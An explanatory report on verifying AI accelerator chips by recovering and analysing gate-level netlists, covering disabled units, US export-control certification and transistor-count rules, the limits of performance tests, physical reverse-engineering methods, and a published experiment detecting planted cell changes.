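# Auditing AI accelerator chips by identifying functional blocks in their gate-level netlists

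## What a netlist is and what an audit of an AI chip would ask of it

A gate-level netlist is a list of the logic gates and storage elements in a digital chip and the wires that connect them. Chip designers produce one on the way from written code to finished silicon, and people who want to understand someone else's chip try to reconstruct one from the chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 peer-reviewed papers, calls this reconstruction hardware reverse engineering. Its established uses include finding security flaws, catching counterfeits and looking for hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits secretly added to a design.

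An audit of an AI chip would use the same methods for a different purpose, to check whether the chip contains the functions its maker has declared and nothing else. The auditor might be an agency that enforces export rules or one party to an agreement about AI computing. Confirming that a chip has no undeclared features is harder than confirming that it has a declared one, because the analyst has to account for everything on the chip rather than just find, say, one encryption unit.

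### The parts of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor designed to run neural networks, which mostly involves multiplying and summing large grids of numbers. Accelerators do this with large arrays of multiply-accumulate units, circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Nvidia calls its arrays Tensor Cores and puts four in each streaming multiprocessor (SM), a larger block that also contains general-purpose arithmetic units and some fast local memory. People usually state the size of an Nvidia chip in SMs. According to NVIDIA (2022), the full Hopper-generation GH100 die (the piece of silicon inside the package) has 144 SMs, 576 Tensor Cores and 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres.

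Much of the remaining silicon keeps the SMs supplied with data. GH100 has 60 megabytes of cache that all the SMs share, twelve controllers for the memory stacks that sit beside the die, and links to other accelerators and to the host computer. Caches, memory controllers and the on-chip network may take up to half of a large chip, according to *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), an article by Cerebras, whose own AI chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer.

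Accelerators also contain hardware for control, security and data handling. Nvidia's description of its later Blackwell Ultra chip includes a scheduler that spreads work over the SMs, video and image decoders, and an engine for decompressing data. According to AMD, the MI455X of 2026 has a command processor that dispatches tasks, a root of trust (circuitry that keeps untrusted firmware from running) and an encryption unit inside the links between chips. Nvidia's chips also carry small security and management processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's confidential-computing features, traces the order in which three of these, the FSP, GSP and SEC2, start up. None of this hardware does the arithmetic that customers buy the chip for, but it helps control what the chip will run and for whom, so an auditor has at least as much reason to examine it as to examine the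 Tensor Cores.

### From code to gates to silicon

Designers describe a chip in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL, in text that looks rather like software. These are the working lines of a very small design:

```
// after each start, fold one sample into the total
busy <= start & ~busy;
if (busy) total <= total ^ sample;
```

Both `total` and `sample` are two bits wide, and `^` is exclusive-or, which amounts to adding without carrying. A synthesis program translates the text into standard cells, the small ready-made circuits in a manufacturer's library. One possible result is:

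```
n1 = NOT(f1)
n2 = AND(p1, n1)      f1 stores n2
n3 = AND(p2, f1)
n4 = XOR(f2, n3)      f2 stores n4
n5 = AND(p3, f1)
n6 = XOR(f3, n5)      f3 stores n6
```

That is a complete gate-level netlist, with three inputs (p1 to p3), six gates and three flip-flops. A flip-flop is a circuit element that stores one bit and updates it on a clock signal. The flip-flops f2 and f3 hold the total, which makes them a register. They and gates n3 to n6 form the datapath, the circuitry that computes on data. The flip-flop f1 and gates n1 and n2 are control logic, which decides when the computation happens. These three also form a finite state machine, a circuit that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them according to its inputs. This one has two states, idle and busy. A start signal moves it from idle to busy, and the next clock tick always moves it back. The flip-flop f1 holds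 the current state, so it is a one-bit state register.

The fan-in cone of a flip-flop is the set of gates that feed it, which an analyst finds by tracing backwards to other flip-flops, the chip's inputs or some depth limit. The cone of f2 is n4 and n3, and the cone of f3 is n6 and n5. Both consist of an XOR gate fed by an AND gate, while the cone of f1 looks different. Even without names, an analyst can reasonably guess that f2 and f3 are two bits of one value and that f1 is something else. The guess is stronger because f1 controls both of the others. Many published methods automate this sort of reasoning, as Karadağ and colleagues describe. Methods that look for state registers often search for feedback as well, because a machine's next state depends on its current one. Here f1 feeds back into its own input through n1, but f2 and f3 also feed back into theirs, since a running total depends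 on the previous total, so feedback alone would flag all three.

Control logic usually makes up a small share of a chip's gates. Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* that a method can therefore score well by identifying little more than the repetitive datapath, even though the irregular control circuits probably contain more of the information an analyst wants. An accelerator looks like an extreme case because it has hundreds of near-identical compute blocks.

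Synthesis has removed much of what the designer wrote, including the comment, the statement that f2 and f3 belong together, and any sign that the exclusive-or is a single operation on a two-bit value. The choice of gates is also partly arbitrary. Another tool, or the same tool with other settings, might have used a multiplexer to select between the old total and the new one, and the circuit would behave identically. On larger designs, the tool may merge logic across the boundary between two modules, which erases that boundary from the netlist. A designer's own netlist can keep signal names and the hierarchy of modules within modules. The list above omits both because an analyst who starts from a finished chip doesn't have them.

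In the next step, layout, software gives each cell a position on the die and routes the wires through stacked layers of metal. The output is only geometry, and the names remain only in the maker's files. Cells that work together often end up close together, which some analysis methods exploit. The factory then prints the geometry in silicon. To recover the netlist from the silicon, an analyst must image the chip layer by layer and recognise the gates and wires by their shapes. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019), in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, assume that an analyst who has done this still knows nothing about the module hierarchy, the synthesis settings or the names of gates and signals. They also mention an easier route, which is to get the netlist from the layout at the foundry or from the design's supplier. An auditor who took this route would have to trust or check that the file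 matches the silicon.

Analysts usually treat the recovered netlist as a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as edges, so that they can use algorithms from graph theory. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019) presents an open-source analysis program built around this representation and designed for netlists of up to billions of gates and connections. A person can read the toy circuit by eye in a minute, but GH100 is too large to read that way.

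### Present, enabled, reachable

An auditor can ask whether a function's circuit is present in the silicon, whether it is enabled on the particular chip being audited, and whether any program can make it run. Evidence on one of these questions is often poor evidence on the others.

A netlist shows which circuits are present in a design, and every die made from the same set of masks shares that design. The maker decides which circuits to enable only after fabrication, when it tests each die and stores the settings, commonly in fuses, which a tester can program only once. The firmware is loaded later still. A netlist can show the gates that a fuse controls, but not which fuses the tester blew in a particular unit. It does limit which circuits can be enabled or used, since neither fuses nor firmware can turn on a circuit that isn't there.

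Many blocks present on a die can be disabled in the product, as Nvidia's H100 shows. It uses the GH100 die, which has 144 SMs. According to Nvidia, the SXM5 version of the H100 has 132 SMs and the PCIe version has 114, but a correct netlist of the die would contain all 144 in either case. Both versions are also listed with ten of the die's twelve memory controllers and 50 of its 60 megabytes of shared cache. An auditor who compared the netlist of an SXM5 unit with its product specification would therefore find twelve SMs, two memory controllers and 10 megabytes of cache that are not in the specification.

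All of this is ordinary manufacturing practice. Large dies almost inevitably pick up defects, and it would be ruinous to discard every die that had one. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, give a standard formula for the share of dies with no defects at all:

Y = (α / (α + λ))^α

Here λ is the expected number of defects per die (the defect density times the area), and α describes how unevenly the defects fall across dies, with a small α meaning they cluster on a few. At the density these researchers use, 0.15 defects per square centimetre, a die the size of GH100 would have about 1.2 defects on average. If α were 2, a value chosen only for illustration, fewer than four dies in ten would be flawless. So makers design chips with many identical units and switch off the bad ones, a practice called floorsweeping.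 AMD does this on the MI300X, disabling two of the 40 compute units on each compute die "for yield management". Cerebras ships a chip with 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active.

Kuruppu and colleagues explain that a maker that wants every copy of a product to have the same specification will also turn off working circuits on the better dies. These matter more to an audit than the defective ones, which are unusable. A working SM disabled by a fuse is a disabled feature, and whether it counts against the maker depends on what the rule or declaration covers.

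The pattern also differs from one unit to the next. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, examined 28 units of the H200, a later product that uses the same die and also has 132 SMs enabled. GH100 groups its SMs into eight clusters of 18. In 23 of the units, six clusters had 16 working SMs and two had all 18. The other five units showed three further patterns, and in the most uneven one a single cluster had only 10 working SMs. The researchers had no netlist. They ran small test programs on powered chips, recorded which SMs would cooperate and measured which ones competed for the same cache bandwidth. This took under a minute per chip, and the results agreed with a debugging tool on every card they checked. This suggests that enablement can be checked with little effort, but a test program of this kind finds only units that respond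 to it, so it would reveal little about a block that lies dormant until it receives a particular signal.

Some programs cannot use every enabled SM at once. Recent Nvidia chips let groups of SMs exchange data directly, and Kuruppu and colleagues tested this feature on the H100, which has 144 SMs, 132 of them enabled. All 132 could run ordinary work, but when a program asked for groups of four or eight, at most 120 could run at once. Software appears to be part of the reason. Fan and colleagues studied an H200 in which eight working SMs never joined groups larger than two, although the hardware should have allowed it. They attribute this restriction to the driver or to firmware on the chip. They add that some SMs become unavailable whenever the user divides the chip into isolated partitions, and that no official documentation explains why.

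A maker can change such restrictions after the sale. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Nvidia typically bundles the firmware for the GSP, one of the management processors, with its driver releases. A finding that software cannot reach some block may therefore hold only for the driver and firmware the auditor tested.

### The four steps of netlist analysis

Even finding out whether a block is present requires analyzing the netlist, because it lists individual gates and doesn't label any group of them as, say, an encryption unit. In their survey, Karadağ and colleagues divide the work of getting from gates to functions into four steps. In partitioning, the analyst sorts the gates into groups that probably belong together, such as the bits of one register or a whole processor core. In module identification, the analyst works out what each group does, often by comparing it with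 a library of known circuits. In algorithmic recovery, the analyst combines those modules with the control logic that sequences them to reconstruct the procedure the circuit carries out. In interpretation, which they call sensemaking, the analyst decides what that procedure is for in the device as a whole.

On the toy circuit, partitioning would separate f1 from the pair f2 and f3. Module identification would label the pair a two-bit exclusive-or accumulator and f1 a two-state machine. Algorithmic recovery would restore roughly the comment that synthesis deleted: after each start, fold one sample into the total. For interpretation, an analyst would still have to determine whether the total is a checksum that guards against transmission errors, part of a cipher, or something the maker has not mentioned. The six gates don't contain enough information to decide, so the analyst would have to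 follow the wires into the rest of the chip. Most published algorithms address partitioning and module identification. Karadağ and colleagues found no proposal for interpretation beyond manual analysis by experts.

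## What US export rules already require to be checked

Two US export rules already require someone to confirm what an AI chip can do before it changes hands. Both come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. The January 2026 rule requires an outside laboratory to certify chips such as the Nvidia H200 before they are shipped to China. The January 2025 rule requires foundries (companies that manufacture chips other companies design) and packaging firms to treat any advanced chip as restricted unless they have particular evidence that it isn't. Neither rule requires anyone to examine a netlist, as the audit described above does, but both are evidence of what regulators think they can check.

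### The laboratory certificate

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Before then, the bureau reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China with a presumption of denial. It now decides case by case if the chip is on sale in the United States, has a total processing performance (a measure of peak arithmetic speed) under 21,000, and has a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule's examples are the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exporters must also meet other conditions, most of them unrelated to the chip's design. For instance, they must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers.

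The exporter must state five figures in the licence application: total processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with anything outside its package), the capacity of the memory inside the package, and peak power consumption. The exporter must also explain any change in the specifications since the product's launch. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must certify that the "technical capabilities and functions" described in the application are accurate. This includes confirming that every figure except peak power consumption is at or below the stated value. The laboratory may test a representative sample of a batch instead of every chip, and the rule doesn't specify a sample size or a test procedure.

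The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from Macau or from a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, may control it. It may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the transaction, or gain from the export beyond its testing fee. The bureau writes in the explanatory part of the rule that laboratories must be free of any ties to manufacturers or suppliers, but the binding text is narrower and doesn't obviously exclude a laboratory that does other paid work for the chip's maker. The exporter also appears to choose the laboratory, which is a common weakness in commercial auditing. The bureau can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters that relied on that laboratory then can't use the case-by-case policy until they find another one.

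The four figures are only examples of "technical capabilities and functions", so a laboratory could check more. But the certificate covers only the functions that the exporter has described. The application must contain performance figures, but the rule doesn't require the exporter to list the chip's functional blocks. A certificate could therefore be accurate even if the chip has a feature that the exporter didn't declare.

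The Bureau of Industry and Security described the testing as a check on "performance and security" when it announced the rule, but the rule itself lists no security property for the laboratory to test. The rule also lets the bureau confirm exporters' certifications by any method it considers appropriate, which would presumably permit a much deeper inspection but doesn't require one.

The laboratory visit also routes the chips through the United States instead of straight from Taiwan to China, which lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff on them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The test may still be useful, but the tariff is a reason not to treat the requirement as a considered judgement about how best to verify a chip.

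### How the rules measure a chip's speed

The definition of total processing performance (TPP) is in the technical notes to the US control list, which the foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), reprints:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The bit length is that of the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. The factor of 2 reflects the datasheet convention of counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. The exporter sums the result over all processing units on the chip. If the chip supports several number formats that give different results, the highest result counts. The calculation ignores the extra speed that many AI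 chips can gain by skipping zeros in the data.

In the official example, a chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. So does one that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A TPP of 4,800 alone puts a chip in the higher of the two controlled performance classes. For the H200, 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* starts from a speed of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so multiplying it by 16 gives the TPP, 15,832. That is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and about three quarters of the new limit for sales to China.

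The figure depends on what the manufacturer states. Under the notes, the rate should be the maximum theoretically possible, which is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its brochure or similar literature. This assumption is sensible as long as manufacturers want their chips to look fast. The January 2026 rule preserves some of that incentive by covering only chips already on sale in the United States, where understating a chip's speed would lose the manufacturer customers. A company that designs a chip mainly to get it past export controls has an incentive to understate its speed.

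The rules are less clear about whether disabled circuits count. The H200 has 132 of its die's 144 SMs enabled. The notes define TPP as a total over all processing units "on the integrated circuit", at the highest rate theoretically possible, which could include the twelve disabled SMs. But a brochure gives the speed of the product as sold, with 132 SMs, which yields a score of 15,832. At the same clock speed, all 144 would score 15,832 × 144/132, or about 17,270. Both scores are below 21,000, so the bureau's use of the H200 as an example doesn't show which reading it intends. The difference would matter for a chip with the same share of disabled units and a stated score of 20,000, because its full die would score about 21,800, which is above 21,000.

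The brochure reading seems more natural, but neither the technical notes nor the discussion of chip measurements in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) mentions disabled units. The control list also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. In the FAQs, the bureau counts the area of the whole logic die, including on-chip memory, so the area of a disabled SM would presumably count as well. If its speed doesn't count toward TPP, a maker that disables SMs lowers the chip's density score without removing anything from the silicon.

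### What foundries and packaging firms must confirm

The bureau issued the January 2025 rule because it had stopped trusting designers' figures. In earlier guidance, it had told foundries to be suspicious of any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that AI chips use). It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold. It also worried that a customer could order a die just under the limit and have another firm package it into a more powerful product.

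The bureau considered having foundries check the design files they hold, but saw two obstacles. Contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential files, and even a foundry that is free to read them may struggle to work out how fast the chip will be. This is the closest that either rule comes to discussing netlist analysis. An auditor may have the same difficulty, because a perfect netlist recovered from the silicon provides roughly the same information as the layout a foundry works from, and the auditor usually lacks the designer's cooperation.

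So the bureau chose things that a manufacturer can readily verify: the production process and the number of transistors. The rule presumes that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip. As originally written, it gave a foundry or packaging firm three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on the bureau's approved list, or has temporary "authorized" status, and supplies a datasheet or other statement that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the thresholds.
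- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging firm on a second approved list attests to the same thing.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras. The rule therefore relies on statements from the companies that design most of the leading American AI chips, and uses the transistor count only for designers the bureau hasn't vetted.

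The Bureau of Industry and Security explained how to do the count in a February 2025 correction to the control-list entry, published under the same title. The quick method is to multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the production process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process could fit 100 million, a 200-square-millimetre die would count as 20 billion and pass. Real dies are rarely packed that tightly, so the estimate may be far too high, but an overestimate that stays under the limit is still good evidence. A 350-square-millimetre die would count as 35 billion and fail, even if it had only 28 billion. In such borderline cases, the company may instead estimate the number by running standard design-verification software on the layout file.

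The transistor count has some independent confirmation because it comes from a company other than the designer. But the designer is often that company's customer, and the entry doesn't require an outside laboratory to repeat the work. Even the more exact method yields only a total, though it uses the same geometry from which an analyst could derive a netlist. A chip with thirty billion transistors could be an AI accelerator or something quite different. The bureau uses that number only because a chip well below it is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

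### The rules in December 2026

Exports under the January 2026 rule started slowly. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By late August a limited number had reached ByteDance and Tencent, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). If these chips went through the procedure in the rule, a laboratory must have certified them, but no laboratory's name or test result appears to be public. The rule requires the exporter to give the bureau the laboratory's name and the certificate, but it doesn't require the exporter or the bureau to publish anything. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many chips a laboratory tests, what it runs on them, or whether any shipment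 has failed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the foundry rule one day after the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader set of controls that it announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China complained in a letter that this had left it unclear whether foundries such as TSMC could skip the new checks when they exported unpackaged dies. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) treats the foundry rule as still in effect in mid-2026. In April 2026, the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) amended the rule to give designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approved status.

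A further rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and leaves fewer ways to overcome the foundry rule's presumption. According to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this narrowing affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. The transistor count was the main way to overcome the presumption for those chips, so fewer cases probably now depend on the count and more on the vetting of designers. The new rule's official summary mentions no change to the laboratory certificate, although the rule amends the parts of the regulations that contain it.

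### What a performance test can and cannot show

A laboratory can measure the four figures by running programs on a powered chip. It can time large matrix multiplications, stream data to and from memory, send data over the external links, and fill the memory to measure its capacity. The results are good evidence of what the tested units can do with the firmware and drivers installed at the time.

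Speed tests are weaker evidence of what a chip can't do than of what it can, and the rule requires the laboratory to confirm an upper limit. TPP is a theoretical peak, while a test measures the speed that a particular program reached. If an H200 scored 17,000, its stated TPP of 15,832 would be false. A score of 14,000 would be consistent with the stated figure, but also with a faster chip running a poorly tuned test program or temporarily restricted by its firmware. A laboratory can reduce this uncertainty by checking the clock speed and counting the working SMs, as Fan and colleagues did on the H200.

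Testing only a sample of chips is another limitation. If one chip in a hundred in a large shipment had a different configuration, a random sample of 100 would miss every chip that differed about 37 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so about 5 percent of the time. This matters for fuse settings and firmware, which can differ between units. It matters much less for circuits in the shared design, because testing one unit would be enough to find them if the test could detect them.

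A speed test usually won't reveal an undeclared function in a chip. It exercises the arithmetic units, the memory and the links, and would give the same result whether or not the chip also contained an encryption unit or a circuit that shuts the chip down on command. More varied tests would help only if one of them happened to trigger the function. If a circuit responds only to one particular 64-bit value, a laboratory that tried a billion values every second would need almost 600 years to try all of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible values.

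These limits matter little for the main purpose of the January 2026 rule. The US government mainly wants to know whether a chip is too fast to sell to China, and an idle encryption unit doesn't make it faster. But the Chinese buyer might care a great deal about whether the same chip contains a hidden shutdown circuit, which the certificate wouldn't rule out. To look for a circuit that stays inactive during testing, an auditor needs either the silicon itself or the design files and some way to check that they match the chip.

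## Recovering or checking a netlist from the physical chip

An auditor may have the maker's netlist, the maker's layout files, or only the chip. An auditor with the netlist can start the analysis at once, but has to trust the maker that the factory built what the file describes. Layout files are more useful because standard design software can derive a netlist from them, and the auditor can also compare them with microscope images of a real chip. An auditor with only the chip has to reconstruct the netlist from microscope images. This is by far the hardest case, and much has been written about it. Of the 187 papers in the survey by Karadağ and colleagues, 87 focus on chips rather than on existing netlists.

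### From a finished chip to a list of gates

Karadağ and colleagues describe five stages, starting with sample preparation. A laboratory removes the package around the die, usually with acid if the package is plastic. Some advanced packages hold several dies under one metal lid, which a milling machine can take off. The laboratory then often cuts straight down through one chip, destroying it, to see how thick each layer is and what it is made of. It uses that information to strip another chip one layer at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding it with ions. It has to keep the surface flat and stop before it damages the layer below. Fyrbiak and colleagues note that flatness is hard to achieve when a layer is very wide compared with its thickness. This makes a die as large as Nvidia's GH100 harder to strip.

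The laboratory photographs each layer before removing it. The features on a modern chip are too small for an optical microscope, so laboratories generally use a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface. Each image covers only a small area, so a single layer may need thousands of overlapping images. In the third stage, stitching, software joins these into one picture of the layer, then lines up the pictures of different layers so that every via (a vertical connection between layers) meets the right wires above and below.

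Next, software has to identify the wires, vias and transistors in the images. Since the logic gates are standard cells, an analyst can identify each type once, by hand, and have software look for the copies. Researchers increasingly use machine learning for this stage, but it needs many labelled images, and a model trained on one chip often does poorly on another because the shapes, materials and preparation differ. Karadağ and colleagues think only large, shared collections of images can solve this problem, but research groups rarely publish real chip images, often for legal reasons. In the last stage, netlist extraction, software traces the wires from gate to gate and writes out a list like the six-gate example above.

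This process destroys the chip. An electron microscope shows only the surface, and a chip's wires are stacked in layers, so the laboratory has to remove each layer to see the next. It can't retake a blurred image once it has removed that layer. Fyrbiak and colleagues mention that a single scratch from dust sometimes ruins a sample. According to Karadağ and colleagues, perfect results require several copies of the same chip. That is tolerable for a product that sells in large numbers.

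But a laboratory takes apart only a sample of chips, and people will use the others. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that this kind of inspection can't cover every chip, because it usually ruins the samples and requires expensive equipment and many hours of an operator's time. An auditor therefore has the same sampling problem as a laboratory that runs performance tests, and usually loses the sampled chips as well.

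Mistakes at one stage carry over into the next. Uneven stripping leaves residue on some parts of a layer and eats right through others. Residue can build up electric charge under the microscope, which degrades the image and makes thin, closely spaced wires hard to tell apart. Most recognition software is designed for clean images. With degraded ones, it may join two wires or break one, which adds a false connection to the netlist or omits a real one. The usual accuracy scores don't show these errors well, because they measure how many pixels the software labelled correctly. A few wrong pixels are harmless in the middle of a wide wire, but between two wires they can create a short circuit in the netlist.

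Some of these errors are easy to catch. In the toy circuit, if a speck of dust hid the wire from flip-flop f1 to gate n5, n5 would have an unconnected input, which a simple program could flag. If the software instead mistook n5, an AND gate, for an OR gate, the netlist would still look legal, but the fan-in cones of f2 and f3 would no longer match, and an analyst might not realise that the two flip-flops hold one value.

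Karadağ and colleagues suggest that some errors may be easier to correct in the netlist, by checking whether its structure is consistent, than in the images. They still expect that people will have to correct the software's output by hand. That could be a lot of work for a chip the size of an accelerator. If the software got one connection in a million wrong, a netlist with a billion connections would contain a thousand errors. Their effect would depend on how well the analysis algorithms tolerate them.

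### The gap in chip generations

Manufacturers name each generation of their production processes with a number of nanometres. This number was once the size of a feature on the chip. It is now mostly a label, but a smaller number still means a newer and denser chip. Transistors have also changed shape. Older ones are flat. Around 2012, manufacturers began to use FinFETs, in which the current flows through a raised fin and the gate (the part that switches the current) wraps over it. Around 2022, they began to use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate completely surrounds the current's path.

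Published work on recovering netlists mostly covers chips with flat transistors. Karadağ and colleagues counted 40 publications that state which generation of chip they used, leaving out some very old ones. Most used chips between 180 and 28 nanometres, from generations introduced between 1999 and 2010. Four covered FinFET chips, and none covered gate-all-around transistors. The count is incomplete because another 39 papers don't give the generation. But researchers who had succeeded with a much newer chip would have had every reason to mention it, unless they were bound by a confidentiality agreement.

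The leading AI accelerators are all made with process generations that researchers have barely studied. TSMC makes GH100 with a FinFET process from its 5-nanometre family. AMD's MI455X contains dies from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which uses gate-all-around transistors. Even the oldest chips presumed restricted under the US foundry rule, those from 16/14-nanometre processes, are in the FinFET range, which only four of the 40 publications address.

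The public literature may well understate what governments can do. Sample preparation and imaging can require equipment worth millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues write that this concentrates practical use in national security and supply-chain work, where people have little reason to publish. Fyrbiak and colleagues say that reverse engineering always succeeds with sufficient resources, and that the real question, which they consider unsolved, is how much time and money it takes.

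Making modern transistors visible is probably not the main obstacle. *3D Atomic-Scale Metrology of Strain Relaxation and Roughness in Gate-All-Around (GAA) Transistors* (2025) uses electron microscopy to measure structure inside the newest type of transistor. When chip makers need the finest possible detail in an inspection, they also use electron microscopes and destroy the spot they inspect. But these measurements cover only small spots, and a laboratory would need good images of every layer across the whole die to recover a netlist.

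X-rays could in principle avoid the stripping, because they pass through the chip and can show all its layers at once. In X-ray tomography, as in a hospital CT scan, an instrument records images from many angles and a computer reconstructs the three-dimensional structure. The sharpest X-ray images of a chip so far resolve details of 4 nanometres, according to the Swiss government's *New X-ray world record*. They show a fairly modern commercial chip, of the 7-nanometre generation. Researchers made them at the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, using ptychography, in which a computer combines many images into one high-resolution picture.

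The remaining difficulty is speed. Fattaruso, in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, reports that the data collection took 40 hours and could in theory be cut to one. The Swiss team gives its speed as 14,000 resolution elements per second, or about two billion elements in 40 hours. If each element is a 4-nanometre cube, the whole image covers a cube about five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) on a side. Covering the area of GH100 would take more than 30 million such cubes, or about 3,700 years of beam time even at one hour each. For now, this technique is suited to examining a few tiny spots.

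The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been developing smaller instruments that don't need a particle accelerator. *Transition Edge Sensors* (2024), a review of a type of X-ray detector, describes a series of these instruments that resolved features down to 160 nanometres. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different detector cut the time to image about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip from about 240 hours to just over ten. Analysis of the new images suggests that less than two hours would have given images about as good. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, which was enough for the 160-nanometre wires on this chip but would be far too coarse for an AI accelerator.

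Preparing a chip for X-ray imaging may be destructive, even though the imaging itself is often described as non-destructive. Fonseca and colleagues thinned their chip until only six circuit layers remained, and the platinum that generates the X-rays sat directly on its back. *BeST* (2026), which tests a new way of reconstructing such images, also used a chip thinned from the back. It reconstructed the chip, a 40-nanometre microcontroller, in cubes of 8.8 nanometres. An auditor therefore shouldn't count on putting a chip back into service after an X-ray examination. These projects also stop at the image, so someone would still have to recognise the circuit elements and trace the connections to get a netlist.

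### An experiment with planted changes

Checking a chip against its design files is easier. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), a good public experiment on this method, tested how reliably an inspector could use it to find small changes that a dishonest factory might make to a chip. The experiment used four chips, from the 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre generations. Moos had designed them during his doctoral research and had them manufactured, so the researchers had both the chips and the true design files.

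In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, a "red team" altered the chips' design files because the finished chips couldn't be altered. For each chip, it replaced ten cells in the file with different cells of the same size. In four of these swaps, the altered file showed a filler cell, which only takes up space, where the real chip had a logic cell, so the logic cell would look like an addition to anyone who trusted the file. In the other six, the file showed a different logic cell from the one on the chip. Across all the chips, 40 of 3,410,580 cells differed from the files, or roughly one in 85,000. A "blue team" then had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

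The blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip until it reached the bottom layer, which contains the cells, and photographed that layer with an electron microscope. The picture of the 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 images. Software stitched them together and aligned the result with the design file. Shifting and rotating the picture was not enough, because stitching errors had distorted it into a slight trapezoid. The software then cut out the image of each cell and checked it against the file. Where the file showed filler, it looked for the bright spots of vias, which would indicate a logic cell. Where the file showed a logic cell, it compared the image with a reference image of the same type of cell.

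| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
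| Hours of imaging (approximate) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing (approximate) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced 360 of the 517 false alarms. Debris and dust, which affected 161 cells, caused some of these errors. At 28 nanometres, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. Puschner said the results gave cause for "cautious optimism", which seems reasonable for chips of this size.

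The software flagged 92.5 percent of the changes (its recall), but only about 7 percent of the cells it flagged really differed from the file (its precision). Such low precision is manageable with about 550 flagged cells because a person can look at them all, although nobody can clear a cell under a speck of dust without preparing another chip. On a much larger chip, it would be a serious problem. The 28-nanometre chip had about 245 false alarms per million cells, and at the same rate a chip with a billion cells would have about 245,000.

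The experiment is less informative about how detection changes between chip generations. The team found three of six replaced cells at 28 nanometres, which is statistically compatible with a true detection rate from about 12 to 88 percent. The 90-nanometre chip had far more false alarms than the 65-nanometre one, so the generation can't be the only factor. The red team also chose the positions of its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would try to make changes that are hard to see.

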